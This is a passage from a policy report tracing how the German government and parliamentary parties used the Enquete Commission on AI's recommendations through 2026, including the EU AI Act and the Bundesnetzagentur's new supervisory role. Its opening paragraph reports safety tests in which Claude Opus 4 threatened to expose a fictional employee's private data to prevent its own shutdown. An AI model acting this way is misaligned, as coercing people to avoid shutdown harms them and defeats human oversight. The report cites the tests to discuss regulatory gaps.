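By 2025, members of the Bundestag were asking the government about the kind of system that the commission had set aside. The preface to one set of questions described tests of Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic. The model had threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown, and it used sensitive data as leverage in 84 per cent of the scenarios.

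The scenario was artificial, but it exposes a gap in rules that classify AI by use. A company might install such a model for an office task that would count as low-risk, while the danger comes from what the model does to complete the task or keep running. Claude Opus 4 also fits poorly into the commission's category of weak AI, because Anthropic did not build it for one specific task.

### The EU AI Act and German law in 2026

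The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans certain practices, sets special requirements for high-risk systems and requires transparency for some other systems, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a report by its committee for digital affairs. The Act also supports innovation, particularly in small companies and start-ups.

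Several of the Enquete Commission's positions resemble this law. It had asked for uniform European rules, strict requirements only for high-risk uses, labels for chatbots, and regulatory sandboxes. But the European Commission had set out the basic approach in its White Paper eight months before the Enquete Commission's final report appeared, and the German government was already preparing to support the European Commission's proposal for a law. The similarities show that the Enquete Commission was close to the European mainstream, not that the EU followed its advice.

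The AI Act differs from the commission's proposals in placing duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the commission, focused on particular tasks, did not anticipate. The Act also does not settle the two questions on which the commission went furthest beyond the government. German constitutional and administrative law still determines whether a government office may leave a discretionary decision to an opaque system, and the rights of works councils remain mainly a matter of national law.

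Each member state has to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and Germany was late in doing so. Die Linke pointed out in a minor interpellation that the government should have published the authorities' contact details by 2 August 2025. The government did not introduce its bill to name them until March 2026.

The Bundestag passed the law that June, as reported in ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). It made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications and energy networks, the central supervisor and contact point for AI. In the digital committee, the CDU/CSU and the SPD had voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens had voted against it, and Die Linke had abstained. Hansjörg Durz, who chaired the committee, was one of the members who had dissented on data protection in 2020.

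The committee amended the bill to require the government to evaluate the new system of supervision within 18 months and again within three years, taking into account the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions and employers. Another change requires the Bundesnetzagentur to keep a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. The committee also decided to meet every six months with people from administration, business, civil society and research, because applying the law is complex and the technology keeps changing. These meetings give members of parliament regular outside advice on AI without a new Enquete commission.

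The law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, a report for the technology site ComputerBase. Further duties under the AI Act applied from 2 August, but the EU had by then postponed others through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to the headline of Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026).

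## How ministries and parties used the commission's work

No rule required ministers to reply to the commission, so members of parliament who wanted to know what had become of its recommendations had to ask. They mostly did so through minor interpellations, where the government decides how much to say. If a ministry mentions or agrees with a recommendation in its answer, this does not prove that the commission changed anything, because the ministry may be being polite or may already have had the same plan.

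### The Greens' 25 questions

In March 2020, the Greens became the first to ask how the commission's work was being used. By then the commission had published only the interim summaries on the economy, the state and health. As far as the Greens knew, the government had never taken up the recommendations of the earlier Enquete commission on the internet and digital society, and they thought this partly explained years of standstill in digital policy.

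The Greens first asked which recommendations the government considered most urgent, what steps it had begun, and which recommendations it rejected. They also asked which of its projects had started before the summaries came out, which would have separated the recommendations the government adopted from those that merely matched its plans. Other questions concerned who in the government was responsible for following up the recommendations, and whether the "digital cabinet", the ministers' committee on digital policy, had discussed them. The Greens then went through the three summaries almost point by point, in most cases asking who would act and with what money, and if nobody would, why not.

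The research ministry replied on 9 April 2020 and dealt with all 25 questions together (Drucksache 19/18616). In the reply, the government welcomed the commission and said it was following its deliberations attentively, but it did not base its actions on preliminary reports or assess them in public. It argued that doing so would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate on it and the government's own work on the update. It added that all available reports and recommendations from relevant bodies would feed into that update.

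These statements are hard to reconcile. The interim summaries were the only findings the commission had published, so either the ministries were using them for the update, or "all available reports" did not include them. The refusal to comment was partly defensible, since a minister who endorsed one group's majority view might have interfered in an unfinished parliamentary discussion. But the government could have answered the question about projects already under way from its own files, without giving an opinion on the commission.

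The exchange shows that the research ministry knew the main recommendations of three project groups by April 2020, because the Greens had spelled them out in their questions. The ministry could not plausibly claim to be unaware of any that appeared in the update eight months later.

### The autumn of 2020

The FDP asked next, shortly before the final report came out, how the government would work the commission's findings into the update. The government answered on 11 November, two weeks after publication, that it had followed the commission's work attentively and had taken the results into account ("berücksichtigt"), but it gave no example.

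The government used the past tense, as if the matter were finished, although the cabinet had not yet adopted the update. Officials can hardly have done more in two weeks than check a nearly complete draft against the 800-page report. They may also have relied on the interim summaries, which the government had declined to discuss in April.

The government gave a clearer answer to another question in the same set. The FDP asked what it thought of a proposal by Bitkom to create AI professorships in subjects such as business and law as well as computer science, and the government replied in one sentence that it shared this view. The comparison is slightly unfair because the FDP had not asked about any particular recommendation of the commission, but the government was free to name one.

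The Bundestag debated the final report on 5 November, but the debate could not bind ministers. That month, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, the AfD cited the report in the research committee to support its motion for a central AI campus. The party had tabled the motion before the report appeared.

Industry responded favourably to the report. On the day of publication, Bitkom (2020) called it a "mammoth work" with a unique overview of AI and of possible policies, and a reference work that would have an effect beyond that day. Praising the report as a reference work does not necessarily mean agreeing with its recommendations. The praise is also partly a prediction, because the value of a reference work depends on whether people keep consulting it.

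### The commission in the 2020 update

The federal government mentions the commission in two places in the update. One is a survey of developments since November 2018, where the government notes that the commission presented its final report, with concrete recommendations, in October and that the Bundestag debated it on 5 November. The survey also covers reports by the Data Ethics Commission and the government's advisory council on global environmental change, along with recommendations from trade associations. It does not include any of the Enquete commission's recommendations.

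The other mention is a box headed with the commission's full name. In it, the government briefly describes the commission's task and says that it followed the work attentively and takes up "relevante Impulse" (relevant ideas) from it in all fields of action. This is the strongest claim the government made about the commission's influence, but it gave readers no way to check it and did not credit any measure in the update to the commission. In the introduction, the government describes the update as the result of seven expert forums with people from business, research, politics and society.

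One can still make the check, at least for the first half of the commission's work, by setting recommendations that the Greens had put to the government in the spring beside what it promised in December:

| Recommendation and project group | Government's promise in the update |
|---|---|
| A brand called "Sustainable AI" (economy) | A brand called "Sustainable AI" |
| An information campaign to spread knowledge and address worries (economy) | Patronage of a free online course, "Elements of AI" |
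| A strategy for AI in health care, with funding settled for five years (health) | Pilot projects in patient care up to 2024 |
| A way for patients to decide against the use of AI (health) | Opting out as a possibility in some uses by public offices |
| Voluntary, graduated and revocable release of patient data for research (health) | Support for common EU conditions for reusing health data |

In most rows, the government addressed the same subject as the commission but chose a different and usually weaker measure. Anyone writing about AI policy in 2020 would have covered public information and health data, so this overlap is poor evidence that the ministries drew on the commission's work.

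The economy group had wanted the brand to align AI policy with the principles of sustainable development, and saw great potential in it. The government wanted it mainly to limit the energy and resources that AI systems consume, though it also mentioned economic and social goals. Coincidence is not very likely, because the idea is specific, both German texts use the same English name, and the research ministry had already seen the proposal in the Greens' ninth question. But one of the seven expert forums dealt with the environment and climate, and a participant could have brought the idea there, either from the commission or from the commission's own source. If the commission influenced the update, it most likely did so here, but the influence was small, since the government promised only to develop the brand and work out requirements and incentives to go with it.

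The economy group had recommended changes to competition law to give companies better practical control over their own data, set clear rules for dominant platforms and make it legally safer for companies to cooperate in the digital economy. In September 2020 the cabinet adopted a bill that dealt with access to data, among other things. In the update, the government says this bill implements several recommendations of a different body, the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, which had reported in 2019. The economy group may well have been following that commission too.

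The government named the advisers, the bill and an example of the advice it had adopted. In the next sentence, it said only that the Enquete commission's report existed and that the Bundestag had debated it.

Industry liked the update less than the report. Bitkom (2020) welcomed it as a signal of AI's importance but found that it lacked clear priorities. It also criticized the lack of targets for the many individual projects, without which nobody could later measure success or correct course. The economy group had asked for indicators a year earlier for much the same reason. Bitkom's criticism therefore supports the group's recommendation, though Bitkom may not have had it in mind.

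### Questions, speeches and borrowed text in 2021

In February 2021, Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz of the AfD asked in *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* whether the government had considered the commission's recommendations when updating the strategy and, if so, how and where in the text. The government had so far avoided this question, and replying only that the recommendations had been "taken into account" would not have answered it.

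Four searches did not find the government's answer to the minor interpellation. The government has to answer these, so it probably did reply, and its reply would be the most direct evidence on the subject. Judging by the update, the reply could have cited only two passages that name the commission, the survey and the box.

The research minister did not mention the commission when she spoke about the update in the Bundestag on 16 April (Karliczek 2021, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung*). Little can be concluded from this, because she hardly described any measure from the update either. She spent much of the speech on vaccines, quantum computers and machines for making microchips, and came to AI as the last of three key technologies.

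On the same day, the Bundestag debated an FDP motion for better conditions for AI applications. In the motion, the FDP-Fraktion's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), the party credited the government and the European Commission with first steps. But it considered the government's projects still uncoordinated, so it demanded that the government carry out its strategy faster. The research committee summarised the motion's 18 demands in its report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021). The summary contains much of the Enquete commission's wording without mentioning the commission.

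The FDP's demand on competition law matches the economy group's recommendation, as the Greens had quoted it a year earlier, almost word for word. Its demand for anonymised public data follows the project group on the state, including the bracketed remarks "licence-free" and "high data quality". For regulatory sandboxes, the FDP used the economy group's examples of a particular hospital and a motorway, and added a training company. The health group had asked for a comprehensive training strategy to establish AI expertise in all areas of health care, and the FDP asked for one covering all areas in which people apply AI. The motion describes its demand on digital infrastructure as running through all areas "beyond mobility too". The motion is not about mobility, so the phrase looks like a leftover from an text about mobility.

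Somebody copied the text, either from the commission's papers or from a document that had already copied them, because the matches are too close to be explained by shared opinions. The FDP had members on the commission and may have felt entitled to reuse what they had helped to write. The motion is the clearest case of anyone using the commission's recommendations, but it had no effect on policy. All five other groups in the research committee recommended that the Bundestag reject it, although each had had members on the commission.

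The SPD and the Greens gave reasons that had little to do with where the demands came from. The SPD considered several of the demands already met and pointed to existing programmes for small companies and universities. The Greens objected that the motion lacked a European initiative and were surprised that the FDP wanted extra regulation. Governing coalitions in the Bundestag very rarely vote for opposition motions, so the result is weak evidence of what the CDU/CSU and the SPD thought of the recommendations themselves.

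When the committee discussed the motion on 5 May 2021, it also had the update before it. The government said the recommendations had been "mit berücksichtigt" (taken into account along with other things) and repeated that it had followed the commission's deliberations attentively. It had now used this last phrase in April 2020, November 2020, the update and May 2021, each time without naming a recommendation it had adopted.

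The SPD said it was very glad that points the commission had discussed intensively and controversially were now coming to the fore, namely that AI should benefit people, the climate and the common good. This claim of influence deserves some weight because the SPD was a governing party with good access to the ministries. But the government had already made the common good an aim in its key points of July 2018, before the commission first met, so the dates do not support the claim on that point. The claim is more plausible for the climate, which the government made central to its new initiatives when it updated the strategy.

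The Greens cited the commission's recommendation to do more for women in education and asked what part this would play in a new programme for AI at universities. According to the committee's report, the government replied that 25 of the 45 newly appointed AI professors were women, but did not say anything about the programme.

The CDU/CSU raised a concern similar to one of the commission's, though without citing the commission. It said that with three ministries in charge, the government had to push AI forward in a unified way and avoid fragmentation. The commission's economy group had gone further, concluding that AI policy needed a central body with authority over the ministries, which the CDU/CSU did not call for.

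Members still remembered the report in May 2021, perhaps because at least three of the six rapporteurs, who drafted the committee's account, had served on the commission: René Röspel of the SPD, Petra Sitte of Die Linke and Andreas Steier of the CDU. Steier reported on his work there in *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*. Any influence the commission had in parliament depended a good deal on former members like these.

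### From 2024 to 2026

By 2024 the SPD, the Greens and the FDP were governing, and the CDU/CSU was in opposition. That June, the research committee considered a CDU/CSU motion for more computing power, German foundation models (large AI models that developers can adapt to many purposes) and help for start-ups. The committee's report, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), does not mention the Enquete commission.

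Speakers from three parties cited the OECD's recent review of AI in Germany as an authority. The CDU/CSU concluded from it that the 2018 strategy had been a good foundation but needed further development. The SPD concluded that German AI research was in very good shape, and the FDP that Germany was already well placed. Government and opposition thus used the same review to support opposite conclusions, much as the AfD had used the commission's report in 2020.

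The OECD had taken the commission's place for fairly ordinary reasons. Its review was new, while the commission's report was almost four years old and predated the public success of large language models. The commission had also concentrated on systems for particular tasks, so it had less to offer on foundation models. An outside organisation that compares countries may also seem more neutral. Turnover among the rapporteurs explains only part of the change. Röspel and Steier were no longer rapporteurs, but Sitte was, and so was Anna Christmann, who had headed the list of Greens behind the 25 questions.

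Some of the subjects the commission had studied were still current. In the same debate, the BSW, a new left-wing party, complained that the motion ignored the effects of AI on workers, which one of the commission's project groups had spent months studying. The committee report only summarises what members said and covers a single motion, so it is too little evidence to conclude that everyone in the Bundestag had stopped using the commission's work.

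In a 2025 minor interpellation on the use of AI by ministries and federal agencies, Die Linke charged that more than 200 federal AI applications were running without the risk classification that the commission had recommended. The charge appears in the federal government's answer, Drucksache 21/2892 of November 2025, because such answers reprint the questioners' text. Its appearance there is not an admission by the government.

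The recommendation was by then almost six years old. The Greens had raised it in March 2020, when they asked, in the twelfth of their 25 questions, what the government was doing to test state AI by risk class. The government declined to comment because the findings were preliminary. That reason no longer applied once the final report appeared in October 2020.

Members of parliament kept asking about related matters in 2026. In July, the government answered questions from Die Linke about its own use of generative AI, which produces text or images (Bundesregierung, 2026). The newspaper *Die Zeit* had reported that at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was written entirely by AI. A month later, the government answered the AfD's questions about the criteria and limits for AI in administrative decisions (Bundesregierung, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher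 Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes*, 2026). The commission had proposed a limit in 2020 for decisions in which officials have discretion.
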